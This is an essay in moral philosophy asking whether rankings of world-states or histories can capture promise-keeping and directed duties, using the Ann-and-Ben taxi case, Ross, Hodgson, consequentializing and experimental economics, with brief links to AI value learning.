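# Can objectives over world-states represent promise-keeping and fair treatment?

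## What would it mean for an objective to represent a motive?

An outcome-based objective is a ranking of possible outcomes, with the instruction to bring about the highest-ranked one available. Classical utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should produce the greatest total happiness, is the best-known example in moral philosophy. Economists attribute such rankings to consumers, and computer scientists write them into software that learns by trial and error. Promise-keeping and fair dealing seem to work differently. Someone who keeps a promise usually does so because she gave her word to a particular person, whether or not she thinks the world will be better for it. Philosophers disagree about whether a ranking of outcomes can capture such a motive. The disagreement matters in practice because developers now train AI systems on objectives inferred from what people do and say.

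In *Value Theory*, Hurka divides ethics into a theory of the right, which concerns acts such as keeping a promise, and a theory of value, which concerns states of affairs such as someone's feeling pleasure. Consequentialists connect the two by holding that one ought always to do whatever has the best outcome. Hurka notes that most of their opponents also accept some duty to produce good outcomes. Some add that certain goods should be respected as well as promoted. For example, they hold that the value of life gives everyone a reason to preserve lives and a separate, stronger reason not to destroy one. The dispute is over whether a ranking of outcomes can account for that further reason.

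### States, histories and acts

Suppose Ann has promised to help Ben move house on Saturday. An objective over end states ranks only how things stand at the end of the day. Ben's furniture may be in the new flat because Ann carried it there, or because a neighbour did while Ann stayed at home. The two end states will differ in Ben's memory and in the messages on his phone, since a world-state includes whatever records of the past exist at the time. Without those traces, the end states would be identical, and no ranking of end states could place one Saturday above the other.

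A history is the whole sequence of states and actions, including who did what and in what order. An objective over histories can distinguish the two Saturdays whether or not the difference between them leaves traces. It can also take order into account. Ann keeps her word if she promises to help and then carries the boxes, but if she carries them before promising, she still owes Ben an afternoon's help. Writers use "outcome" for both end states and histories, and much of the argument about promises depends on which they mean.

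One can also rank acts directly, placing keeping one's word above breaking it regardless of the consequences. This differs little from ranking histories, because histories contain acts. Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) treats doing something as a trivial way of promoting the doing of it, so that every reason becomes a reason to promote something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* objects that this simplification is not harmless. A person may have a reason not to assault anyone that is not, in itself, a reason to reduce the number of assaults in the world. Likewise, Ann may have a reason to help Ben that is not also a reason to promote promise-keeping, whether her own or anyone else's.

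### From preferences to a utility function

Ann cannot be sure how Saturday will go, so a ranking of outcomes does not yet rank her options. Expected utility theory supplies the missing step. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the act makes it:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes o, and U(o) is a number that measures how far the agent prefers o to the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but encumbered 5, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5. Leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. (Decision theorists call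 the rain a "state", meaning something outside the chooser's control that affects the result. A world-state is a different thing.)

Suppose we replace 0, 5 and 10 with 2, 4 and 8, which keeps the outcomes in the same order. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected value of 4.4 and taking it has a value of 4, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it. The spacing of the numbers matters as well as their order, because it represents the walker's attitude to gambles. On the original numbers, she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and a gamble with an even chance of free hands or a soaking. On the new numbers, she would take the gamble if the chance of free hands were better than one in three. The forecast puts that chance at four in ten, which is enough on the new numbers but not on the original ones.

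A utility function is derived from preferences in the same way. If the gambles someone would accept are consistent with one another, they determine the utilities she assigns to outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that four conditions are enough. She can compare any two prospects; her preferences never form a cycle; any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset if its probability is small enough; and mixing the same third prospect into two options does not reverse her preference between them. Under these conditions, there is a utility function such that she prefers one prospect to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

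The theorem puts no limit on what she may care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasizes that preferences need not be selfish, and it cites Amartya Sen's proposal that each person needs several rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one that includes her sympathy for others, and one for her commitments, which may require her to act against her interest. The theorem also doesn't describe how anyone thinks. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, rational people merely act *as if* they maximized expected utility, and they may not even have the concept.

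There is a quick argument that outcome-based objectives can represent promise-keeping. If Ann's preferences over histories meet the four consistency conditions, some utility function fits them, and maximizing it leads to the choices she would make anyway. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the choices would match under that assumption. It doesn't explain why Ann chooses as she does.

### Ann, Ben and the two strangers

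On Saturday, there is only one taxi left, and Ann needs it to reach Ben. Two strangers need it to travel together in the opposite direction, because each has promised a friend the same sort of help. If Ann takes the taxi, she keeps her promise and both strangers break theirs. If she gives it up, the reverse happens. The three promises matter about equally to the people who received them, and nothing else is at stake.

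The case follows one that Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, uses to isolate a feature of ordinary moral thinking. If broken promises are bad, and Ann's task is to see that there are as few of them as possible, she should hand over the taxi. Most people who take promises seriously would hesitate to say so. The strangers' promises are the strangers' business, and it is Ben who is waiting for Ann. (The verdict is less secure than in the parallel case in which one must kill an innocent person to stop others killing two. A reader who thinks that Ann may be generous to the strangers can imagine a weightier promise.)

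Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if it gives every agent the same aim, such as that fewer promises be broken, and agent-relative if it refers back to the agent, as in "that I keep *my* promise". Philip Pettit's test, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is whether one can state the reason in full without a pronoun referring back to the person who has it. He includes a promise among his examples of reasons that need such a pronoun. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling illustrate the difference with parents in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011). If we all share the aim of promoting parental care, I must neglect my own children whenever that would increase the total amount of care. If each parent has a distinct aim, I look after my children and you look after yours.

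Ann's refusal to give up the taxi has the form of a constraint. *Consequentializing Constraints* (Portmore, 2021) defines a moral view as containing a constraint against a type of act if the view forbids an agent to commit such an act even to prevent two or more other agents from each committing a morally comparable one. A constraint can be absolute, or it can stop applying once the harm at stake passes some threshold.

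Neither term yet refers to Ben. A rule such as "never break a promise" could bind Ann in the way a private vow does, but a promise, unlike a private vow, is made to another person. Stephen Darwall argues in *Bipolar Obligation* that the promiser has a duty *to the promisee*, in addition to her moral duty to do as she said. A directed duty like this is one that a person owes to someone in particular, whom she wrongs if she fails in it.

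De Kenessey (2024), in *Two concepts of directed obligation*, distinguishes two sets of features in a promise like Ann's to Ben. First, Ben's right gives Ann a weighty reason to come that does not depend on the results. Ben can usually waive the right just by saying so, and if Ann does not come, she owes him an explanation and some attempt to make it up to him. Second, Ben may be in a position to demand that she come and to resent her if she stays away without excuse. The first set can hold without the second. If Ann's child falls ill on Saturday morning, she is right to go to the hospital and Ben has no ground for resentment, but she still owes him an explanation. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, make a similar point with the old example of someone who misses a dinner with a friend to save a drowning child. Saving the child matters more than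 keeping the promise, but the promise still explains why the person owes the friend an apology.

### Three tests

One might want at least three things from an objective meant to represent Ann's motive, and discussions go wrong when people confuse them.

The objective ranks Ann's options as a person of her character would, in the taxi case and in the other cases she might face.

*Same reasons.* An option ranks highest because Ann owes it to Ben, which is also what counts in its favour for her.

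*Usable for training.* Someone can compute the objective from information that a learning system actually receives, and the system can improve by it.

An objective that ranks histories by how few promises Ann herself breaks selects the right act in the taxi case. Ann goes to Ben because giving up the taxi would add a broken promise to her total, which doesn't include the strangers' promises. But Ben matters in this ranking only because breaking a promise to him would raise that total, and any other promisee could take his place. If Ben asked her why she had come, "because I promised you" would be a good answer, but "because my total would otherwise have gone up" would be a strange one, and he might fairly take offence at it. Knoks and Slavkovik call a response *fitting* when it is also made for the right reason. In their example, a person who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people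 are dying responds fittingly, while one who gives the same money because it makes her look good does not.

Agreement in a single case is weak evidence of agreement in general. Hammerton lists four rules that all require the promiser to take the taxi, and shows that they give different verdicts in other cases. Suppose Ann can keep her promise to Ben today only by making it impossible to keep two equally serious promises next week. If the rule is to minimize her promise-breaking over time, she should break her promise to Ben. If the rule is to minimize it at each moment, she should keep her promise to him. Under a flat ban on breaking promises, she does wrong whichever she chooses. Anyone who wants an objective to pass the verdict test must therefore decide what the right verdicts are in cases like this one, where people who keep their promises may well disagree.

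With enough ingenuity, one might still build a ranking that matches Ann's choices in every case, which philosophers call consequentializing. A defender of such a ranking can answer the complaint about reasons by saying that the ranking was only meant to identify the right acts, and that Ann is free to think about Ben while she performs them. That may be a good defence of the ranking as a standard of conduct, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the ranking represents her motive.

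Training raises separate difficulties. An objective over whole histories might match Ann's verdicts exactly but be useless to an engineer, because nobody can reliably detect from the available data whether a promise was made, waived or broken. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to maximize a numerical reward, the usual kinds of reward function may also be unable to express such an objective. A score that users assign to a system's answers is easy to train on but may agree with neither Ann's verdicts nor her reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that a system trained in this way can offer no justification for what it did beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward".

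Which test matters depends on why one is asking. In ethics, the question arises because promises are among the classic counterexamples to consequentialism. If a ranking of outcomes can match the verdicts, the counterexample is much weaker, and the remaining dispute is about reasons. Value learning is the attempt to infer what an artificial system should aim at from human behaviour, choices or statements. The question arises there because the standard methods assume an answer to it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how researchers treat a person's behaviour as approximately maximizing a sum of rewards, then search for a reward function that would explain it. They object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which such a function leaves out. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise criticizes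 developers for using preferences in place of values when they train models on human feedback. In the case of Ann's taxi ride, a record of her choice would be the same whether she went because she owed it to Ben, because she wanted to keep her tally down, or because she wanted to be seen as reliable.

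## Do the good effects of keeping promises explain the duty to keep them?

The simplest way to bring promises under an outcome-based objective is to treat keeping them as a means to good states. Ann's help gets Ben's furniture to the new flat. Her promise had already let him stop worrying and saved him the cost of hiring movers. An objective that ranks states by how well people's lives are going would count all these benefits without mentioning promises. Judging each act separately by its consequences is called *act consequentialism*, or *act utilitarianism* if only well-being makes consequences better.

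Most of the good effects come from what promises lead people to expect. Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, gives the example of someone who promises a friend a lift to the airport. The friend makes no other arrangements, so failing to turn up does more harm than never offering would have. David Hume pointed to a wider benefit. Two farmers can bring in both their harvests if one helps this week and the other next week, but the first has little reason to start unless he can rely on the second. A general custom of keeping promises lets him do so. P. S. Atiyah, who did not endorse the utilitarian account, thought that the value of satisfying expectations could even explain some of the detailed rules, including why a promise must be communicated and accepted before it binds, why some promises bind more tightly than others, and why fraud or coercion cancels one.

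### A thousand units against a thousand and one

The standard objection comes from Ross's *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930). Ross supposes that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while doing something else would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom he has promised nothing. The other effects of the two acts are equally good. Under act utilitarianism, he should break the promise. Ross thinks only a much larger difference would justify breaking it.

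He thinks it is sometimes right to break a promise. For example, he would miss an appointment made for a trivial purpose if that allowed him to prevent a serious accident. A promise gives us a reason to keep it in its own right, but a stronger duty, such as relieving distress, can override that reason. He calls this kind of duty a *prima facie* duty.

In a second version of the case, Ross has promised A a service worth 1,000 units and could instead do A a different one worth 1,001. Again he denies that the extra unit settles the matter. Since A benefits either way, the objection can't be about fairness between A and B. Similarly, if Ann has promised to help Ben move, she is not free to decide on her own to paint his kitchen instead because it would do him slightly more good.

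Utilitarians reply that the other effects of the two acts are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's confidence in promises and breaking one weakens it. Suppose these effects are worth 30 units of good and 20 units of harm. Keeping the promise to A is then worth 1,030 units instead of 1,000, and helping B is worth 981 instead of 1,001. Ross answers that this only changes how much B must gain before utilitarianism favors breaking the promise. If B would gain 1,051 units, breaking it is worth 1,031 and keeping it 1,030, so the utilitarian must still say that a difference of one unit is enough to release the promiser.

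Ross and the utilitarian both allow a promise to be broken when doing so produces enough extra good. For the utilitarian, the extra good required depends entirely on x + y, the total effect on trust, and falls to zero when there is no such effect. Ross would still require some extra good in that case. (He also suspects that his opponents greatly exaggerate how much a single broken promise damages general confidence.) A case in which nobody's trust is at stake is therefore needed to tell the two views apart.

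### Promises that nobody else knows about

Ross imagines two men dying together, alone, one of whom has made the other a promise that he can still fulfil. Whether he keeps it will have no effect on general confidence in promises. Ross suspects that anyone who thinks this ends the duty has not reflected on what a promise is.

The promisee in that case may still be alive to be disappointed. Liberman recounts a case from Ross's later book, *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), that rules this out. B promises A, who is dying, to pass A's property on to C. C has never heard of the promise, and someone else, D, could make better use of the property. Utilitarianism requires B to give the property to D, but Ross says honest people would not see the matter that way.

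Some utilitarians accept the conclusion. Smart (1956) discusses a man who promises a friend dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's money to a jockey club. Smart sees nothing wrong in giving it instead to a hospital that can do more good with it. The promise is secret, so breaking it cannot weaken anyone's faith in promises. Páll Árdal, who was criticizing expectation-based theories rather than defending utilitarianism, observed that people die happier if they know that others generally keep deathbed promises. That gives a utilitarian a reason to support the custom, but it gives the survivor no reason to keep a promise nobody else will ever hear of.

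Alastair Norcross tries to explain why the utilitarian verdict sounds wrong even if it is right. In his example, John promised his dying grandfather to return a stolen statue to a long-abandoned temple, and on the way a merchant offers him a moderate sum for it. Selling it would do more good. Norcross suggests that someone with a proper commitment to promises would find it hard to sell, so we may be confusing the judgment that John should keep his word with the judgment that doing so reflects well on his character. He adds that John's attachment to his promises may do more good over his lifetime than a weaker one would, even though it leads him to act wrongly in this case. Liberman replies that this does not settle the original dispute, because on Norcross's account John still acts wrongly when he returns the statue.

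One can also doubt the examples. Thomas Carson says he cannot think of a real choice in which one act produces exactly 1,000 units of good and the other 1,001. Norcross finds it hard to describe in detail any case where breaking a promise obviously has better results and is also obviously wrong. If the gain is small, it is unclear whether there is one, and if it is large, most people would break the promise. Liberman tries to meet this difficulty with a case in which two strangers, Alyssa and Brendan, are on a plane that has been stuck on the tarmac for hours. At his request, she promises to post a one-star review of the airline. He will never check, one more review will change nothing, and writing it would take her a few irritating minutes. Liberman thinks Alyssa has at least a weak obligation to write it, though she concedes that convinced utilitarians will not share her reaction.

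Such examples do not settle the dispute in moral theory. As Peter Singer argued in 1972, they cannot persuade anyone who trusts the utilitarian principle more than ordinary moral convictions. But a utilitarian who rejects those convictions can no longer claim that the principle matches them, and an objective must match promise-keepers' verdicts to represent their motive. If promise-keepers would give the property to C, and an objective ranks giving it to D higher, the objective does not match their verdicts, whoever is right about ethics.

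### Practices and rules

In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls proposed that the good effects instead justify the *practice* of promising, whose rules then determine what people should do. A baseball player who has had three strikes cannot ask for a fourth on the ground that it would be best overall. He can argue for changing the rules, but that is a different activity from batting. Similarly, we can debate which excuses the practice of promising should allow, but someone who has made a promise cannot defend breaking it by a general appeal to utility, because ruling out that appeal is part of the point of the practice.

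Rule consequentialism generalizes the idea. In Brad Hooker's version, which Liberman examines at length, an act is wrong if the ideal code of rules forbids it. The ideal code is the one that would have the best expected results, with some priority for the worst off, if nearly everyone in each new generation internalized it. It may differ from the code people now accept. Hooker argues that the ideal code would not contain the rule "keep your promises when doing so is beneficial". Keeping a promise is often a burden, so people would too readily persuade themselves that it would benefit nobody. Promisees would foresee that and lose the assurance that makes promises worth having. The ideal code therefore requires people to keep some promises even when doing so does no good.

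An old objection is that any such code will collapse into act consequentialism. If a rule would do better with an exception for some type of case, the ideal code should include that exception, and after enough exceptions the code will give the same verdicts as maximizing the good each time. Hooker can answer that people have to learn the code. Teaching a long list of exceptions takes time and effort, and at some point this burden outweighs the benefit of adding more.

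Liberman's own criticism is that Hooker's argument would also rule out excuses that nearly everyone accepts, including Ann's when her child falls ill. If promisers are so eager to escape their promises that they cannot be trusted to judge whether a promise is beneficial, they can hardly be trusted to judge whether they made it under a false belief, or whether a more important duty conflicts with it. Liberman suggests that Hooker might avoid this problem with a code that allows more excuses but tells other people to blame anyone who misuses them. It is uncertain whether such a code would permit exactly the right breaches.

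Even if it did, the ranking of outcomes would have a smaller role than it had at the start. It is used to select a code, which then determines the act. When Ann keeps a useless promise, she does not bring about the best outcome available to her, and under the theory she should not try to. This improves the theory's verdicts by giving up the instruction to bring about the highest-ranked outcome. It also gives Ben an odd role in the explanation, since Ann's duty to him rests on what would happen if nearly everyone had learned a certain rule.

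### Hodgson's circle

The trust reply assumes that people rely on promises. D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that they could not if everyone were an act-utilitarian and knew that everyone else was. Piper's *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* reconstructs the argument, as does MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15*, a teaching note on Singer's response. The argument applies to Ann and Ben as follows.

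1. Ann will come on Saturday only if coming has the best consequences.
2. Whether it does depends on whether Ben expects her. If he does, he will hire no movers and her absence will leave him stranded. If he does not, he will manage without her and she can do more good elsewhere.
3. Ben knows this, so he will expect her only if he has reason to think that she will come.
4. He has reason to think so only if he has reason to believe that she thinks he expects her.
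5. Ann can follow his reasoning as well as he can follow hers. She has no reason to think that he expects her unless he already has a reason to do so, and his reason was supposed to come from her.
6. The words "I promise" do not break the circle, because both of them know that she will do what is best on Saturday whatever she has said.

The benefits of promising would then disappear from a society that cared only about benefits. Hodgson made the same argument about telling the truth.

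In an invented example, if Ben expects Ann, her coming is worth 10 and her staying away is worth 2. If he does not expect her, her coming is worth 6 and her staying away is worth 8. Two patterns are stable: he expects her and she comes, or he does not expect her and she stays away. In each, both act on correct beliefs, and Ann does what is best given what Ben has done. Neither of them can work out which pattern they are in from the utilitarian principle alone, applied to one act at a time.

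David Lewis replies in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). He argues that Hodgson tacitly assumes his utilitarians have no premises to reason from except those he puts into the example. Real people would also know how they and others had behaved before. If promisers have usually turned up in the past, Ben has a reason to expect Ann, Ann has a reason to think he expects her, and coming is then the best thing she can do. Such a precedent can settle a coordination problem even if it arose by chance.

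Piper objects that Lewis assumes what he needs to explain. The precedents come from a society in which people kept promises for other reasons, and she thinks utilitarian reasoning alone could never have produced them. She also thinks the utilitarians could not keep the old habits as rules of thumb. Once everyone knows that everyone will follow a rule only when doing so is best, she argues, past behaviour under different principles is no longer a guide to what people will do.

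Lewis successfully answers Hodgson's claim that there could be *no* reason to expect people to keep their promises, because one reliable precedent would be such a reason. Piper reasonably asks where the first precedent came from, but people who already have precedents can make plans without answering that question.

Lewis's reply leaves act-utilitarians with a weak kind of promise. Singer suggested that among them "I promise to come" could mean roughly "I now think that coming will be best, and I know that you will rely on it." According to the MIT handout, this probably differs little from a prediction, and the value of the practice probably adds little, since one broken promise does little harm to a practice and ordinary advantages would easily outweigh that harm. Mackie's *The Disutility of Act-Utilitarianism* (1973) defends act-utilitarians against the charge that they could not cooperate,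 but accepts that promising would have only a limited role among them. Mackie argues that promises normally help people with different purposes to reach a compromise, whereas act-utilitarians all have the same purpose. In the taxi case, if Ben knew that Ann was an act-utilitarian, he would expect her to give the taxi to the two strangers despite her promise.

An act-utilitarian might try to avoid the problem by keeping her principles to herself, and Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century defender of utilitarianism, thought that she sometimes should. Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, explains why. If Ann's neighbours know that she will break any promise when that does more good, they can work out when she will do it. Her exceptions will then no longer be secret, and the common rules will break down. Sidgwick concluded that utilitarians should also keep fairly quiet about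 the opinion that secrecy can make an act right. Act utilitarianism could still be true, because, as the MIT handout points out, people might do better not to live by a true principle. But the argument does mean that the good effects of promising depend on many people keeping their promises for other reasons.

### Expectation or authority

If the duty does not come from the total good, it may still come from the promisee's expectation. T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that breaking a promise is wrong because it violates an expectation that one has deliberately raised in someone else. On his view, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. This test is not consequentialist, and a disappointed promisee may have a reasonable complaint even if a stranger gained slightly more than she lost.

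The difference from utilitarianism matters because a utilitarian who bases the duty on the value of assurance has to accept additional duties. Cholbi (2014), in *A Plethora of Promises*, argues that if assuring someone does enough good to make keeping a promise obligatory, it will often do enough good to make *giving* the promise obligatory. This conflicts with most people's view that making a promise is optional. In his example, Matilda and Ned would both be happier married but are wary of commitment after earlier disappointments, so they seem to have a moral duty to make their vows. Liberman accepts that some such cases will remain, but thinks they are rarer than Cholbi supposes, because Ned may want Matilda to marry him only if she does so freely.

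Expectation-based accounts also have difficulty explaining why a promise binds when no one expects it to be kept. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, another paper by Liberman, describes a borrower so unreliable that the lender does not expect repayment, whatever he promises. It would be strange if his bad reputation released him from his promise. Creating an expectation is not sufficient for a promise either. Someone who puts on his coat leads everyone in the room to expect him to leave, but he has not promised to leave.

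David Owens and Seana Shiffrin explain the duty by appealing to a *normative power*, an ability to change what people owe one another by communicating the intention to do so. On this account, Ann's promise transfers to Ben the authority to decide whether she will help him on Saturday. That explains why he can release her by saying so, and why the unreliable borrower is still bound. It also allows for what Owens calls bare wrongings, in which the promiser wrongs the promisee without harming anyone. Both defend the power by pointing to something valuable that people could not have without it. For Shiffrin, this includes close relationships between equals, in which each person must be able to give the other a say over what she does.

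Deathbed promises, which cause utilitarians so much trouble, are also a problem here, because once A has died, nobody holds the authority that B gave him. Liberman also argues that a person can make a promise without intending to bind herself. She might promise her brother to look after his baseball glove to put his mind at ease, foreseeing but not intending that this will bind her. She proposes that a promise expresses a resolution, which is an intention that resists reconsideration. On her account, expressing a resolution to someone who accepts it commits a person to act, whether or not she has formed that resolution.

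Whether the duty rests on expectation or authority affects what an objective would have to contain. An expectation is a state of Ben's mind, and a ranking of world-states can easily rank lower those in which he is disappointed. Authority is a matter of who may decide what, and Ben has it because Ann made him a promise in the past. If he had only dreamed the promise, his mind and circumstances could be the same, but Ann would owe him nothing. If Owens and Shiffrin are right, an objective needs the history even to determine whether there is a duty.

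### Keeping one's word in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether people keep promises because their partners expect them to or because they gave their word. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had pairs of anonymous strangers play a game. The first player could end the game with $5 each or leave the outcome to the second. The second could take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player a five-in-six chance of $12. Because the roll could fail, a first player who got nothing could not be sure the second had been selfish. The share of second players who chose to roll was 44% without messages and 67% when they could first write to their partners.

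Charness and Dufwenberg attributed the difference to guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than one believes they expect. Second players who rolled tended to believe that their partners expected them to roll. But the choice may have caused the belief instead, since someone who has decided to keep her word may then assume that her partner is counting on it.

*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated the two explanations by switching partners. Participants exchanged messages in pairs before learning which of them would choose between keeping the larger sum and rolling the die. Some choosers then got a new partner. These choosers knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier messages with someone else, but the new partner did not know about the switch. A chooser could therefore face someone who was relying on another participant's promise. About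 73% of choosers rolled when they had made the promise to that partner themselves, compared with about 54% when another participant had made it. Choosers' estimates of what the partner expected were similar in both situations, so expectations could not explain the gap.

Expectations still matter to people who have made a promise. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and Expectations*, varied the reliability of a random device that determined whether promisers would get the chance to perform, which changed how much their partners could expect. Promisers who got the chance were more likely to keep their word when those expectations were higher. Ederer and Stremitzer concluded that people dislike disappointing expectations that their own promises support. Giving one's word still appears to make a difference, as Vanberg's result suggests, but the other person's expectations can add to it.

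These percentages don't show whether anyone has a duty to keep a promise. Whatever the choosers did, Ross could still say that those who had promised to roll ought to have rolled, and Smart could still defend giving the money to the hospital. The experiments are evidence against the claim that people keep promises only because of what their partners expect. They provide less evidence about what else moves people, because Vanberg's switch changes two things together. A chooser who keeps her original partner and takes the larger sum breaks her own word and wrongs the person she gave it to. If she takes the larger sum after the switch, she does neither. The gap between 73% and 54% would therefore appear whether choosers cared about what they owed their partners or only wanted to avoid having broken a promise.

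## Can the outcome be redescribed to include who broke the promise?

A consequentialist can answer Ross's case of the secret deathbed promise by counting the breach itself as something bad. Nobody is disappointed when the property goes to someone other than the promised heir, but the history then contains a broken promise, so a ranking of histories can place it lower. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes the general method from a 1993 paper by James Dreier, which is to take the features of an act that a moral theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences.

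Brown makes the method precise. The first step is to list which options are right and which are wrong under the theory in every possible choice. The second is to look for a ranking of outcomes on which the best available outcomes are always those of the right acts. If there is such a ranking, the same acts are right under the original theory and under the instruction to maximize. The two may still differ on why an act is right, which Brown deliberately sets aside.

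Baumann, in *Going Algorithmic*, describes two ways of defending the claim that a breach is one of its own consequences. Andrew Oldenquist argued in 1966 that almost any act can count as the effect of an earlier one, so that a lie is a consequence of speaking in a certain way. This stretches the word "consequence" far, and most later writers prefer Dreier's suggestion that some consequences are *constitutive*. Someone who practises her badminton serve becomes fitter and more accurate as a result, but she may also value having practised, which is part of what she did and not an effect of it. In the same way, Ann's having broken her promise is a constitutive consequence of breaking it. An objective over histories needs no special notion of consequence, because a history already contains the act.

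### Ann's numbers

In the taxi case, either Ann breaks her promise to Ben or two strangers break theirs. Suppose each broken promise counts as a loss of 1, whoever breaks it. The loss is then 2 if Ann keeps her promise and 1 if she breaks it, so by this measure she should hand over the taxi. Including the breach in the outcome is not enough to produce the verdict a promise-keeper would give.

One might make Ann's promise more important by assigning a loss of 10 if she breaks it and 1 if anyone else breaks theirs. That gives the right answer for Ann. But if everyone uses this ranking, a stranger who could save Ann's promise only by breaking his own should break it, since he would prevent a loss of 10 by causing a loss of 1. Baumann points out that theories with constraints require each person to keep his or her own promise, and no fixed set of weights can favour both Ann's promise and the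 stranger's.

Howard's *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* discusses a case from Mark Schroeder that shows the problem is not just a poor choice of numbers. Schroeder's case is about killing, but it works equally well for promises. Call the strangers Carl and Dina, and suppose that any one of the three could break his or her own promise to ensure that the other two promises are kept. Suppose also that an additional breach always makes an outcome worse.

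1. Ann should keep her promise, so "Carl and Dina break theirs" must be better than "Ann breaks hers".
2. "Ann breaks hers" is better than "Ann and Dina break theirs", which contains an additional breach.
3. Carl should keep his promise too, so "Ann and Dina break theirs" must be better than "Carl breaks his".
4. "Carl breaks his" is better than "Carl and Dina break theirs", which again contains an additional breach.

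"Carl and Dina break theirs" would therefore have to be better than itself, which is impossible.

The usual solution is to give each person a separate ranking. In Ann's, her own breach counts as a loss of 10 and anyone else's as a loss of 1. In Carl's, his own breach counts as 10 and Ann's as 1. In Ann's ranking, the total loss is 2 if she keeps her promise and 10 if she breaks it, so she takes the taxi, and Carl would do the same in her place. Consequentializers say that the outcome in which Ann breaks her promise is worse *relative to Ann*, not that it is worse *for* her, since she might be better off staying at home. Critics doubt that "good relative to Ann" makes sense as a kind of goodness, but the arithmetic requires only a separate set of numbers for each person.

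These numbers also set a threshold. Ann should keep her promise if nine strangers' promises will be broken as a result. At ten, either choice is acceptable, and at eleven, she should give up the taxi. The procedure doesn't determine whether ten is the right threshold, so whoever builds the ranking must already know how many strangers' promises would justify letting Ben down.

### Ann's own later promises

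Under a ranking that varies only with the agent, Ann should still minimize her own breaches. The review of Portmore's *Commonsense Consequentialism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a parallel example, in which a ban on murder becomes the aim of minimizing the murders that *I* commit. In the earlier case, Ann can keep her promise to Ben only by breaking two of her own promises next week. Keeping today's promise carries a penalty of 20 and breaking it a penalty of 10, so under this ranking she should let Ben down.

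Some people would accept that verdict, but Baumann notes that deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, typically forbid breaking a promise now in order to break fewer later. To match them, the ranking must also vary with time. Suppose a breach that Ann commits today counts as a loss of 10, and her later breaches and other people's count as 1 each. Keeping her promise to Ben then leads to a loss of 2, and breaking it leads to a loss of 10. Next week, breaking a promise due then counts as 10, and a breach from today counts as 1.

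One result is that Ann's rankings at different times conflict. If she keeps her promise to Ben and breaks the two later ones, next week's ranking will put the loss at 20, whereas letting Ben down would have been a loss of only 1. She can foresee today that she will then rank her present choice as the worse one. The conflict can also give her a reason to interfere with her future choices. Suppose that next week she will be able to prevent two strangers' promises from being broken by breaking one of hers. She should hope today that she does it, because today's ranking puts the loss at 1 instead of 2, but next week she should refuse, because breaking her promise will then count as a loss of 10. If she could commit herself now, at little loss, to breaking it, today's ranking would favour doing so.

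A defender might object that someone who deliberately makes a promise impossible to keep has already broken it. That would rule out the commitment, because Ann would be breaking a promise today, with a loss of 10. But it would also change the earlier case. If keeping her promise to Ben makes the two later promises impossible to keep, she would break both of them today, and the losses would again be 20 for keeping her promise to Ben and 10 for breaking it. The verdict therefore depends on when a promise counts as broken, which the procedure cannot determine.

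### Absolute bans and small risks

Some theories forbid certain acts whatever the alternative. No finite weight can match an absolute ban, since enough breaches by other people would outweigh it. Baumann says that the consequentialized version has to make the disvalue of the forbidden act infinite. This creates difficulties even without risk. Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, observes that if everyone shares a ranking on which each killing is infinitely bad, a million killings are no worse than one. Similarly, if each of Ann's own breaches were infinitely bad, she would have no reason to break one promise rather than three. Dreier's version avoids this by giving the ban *lexical priority*, which means comparing outcomes first by how many forbidden acts they contain, and considering everything else only if that number is the same.

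The infinite weight fails under risk. Suppose that Ann can travel to Ben's by train, with a 1% chance of not getting there, or by an old bicycle, with a 40% chance. If breaking her promise has a utility of minus infinity, the expected utility of taking the train is 0.01 × (−∞) and that of cycling is 0.4 × (−∞). Both equal minus infinity, so the calculation gives her no reason to prefer the train. If she has made no promises yet, she should never make one, because any chance of breaking it would give her an infinite expected loss. Infinite weights also violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, that any outcome, however bad, can be offset if it is improbable enough.

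Lexical priority does better here. Ann first minimizes the chance that she will break her promise, so she takes the train. But the smallest difference in that chance outweighs everything else. If sleeping outside Ben's building on Friday night raised her chance of arriving by one in a million, she ought to do it, however much she or anyone else would suffer. Other considerations would count only when two options carried exactly the same risk, which rarely happens.

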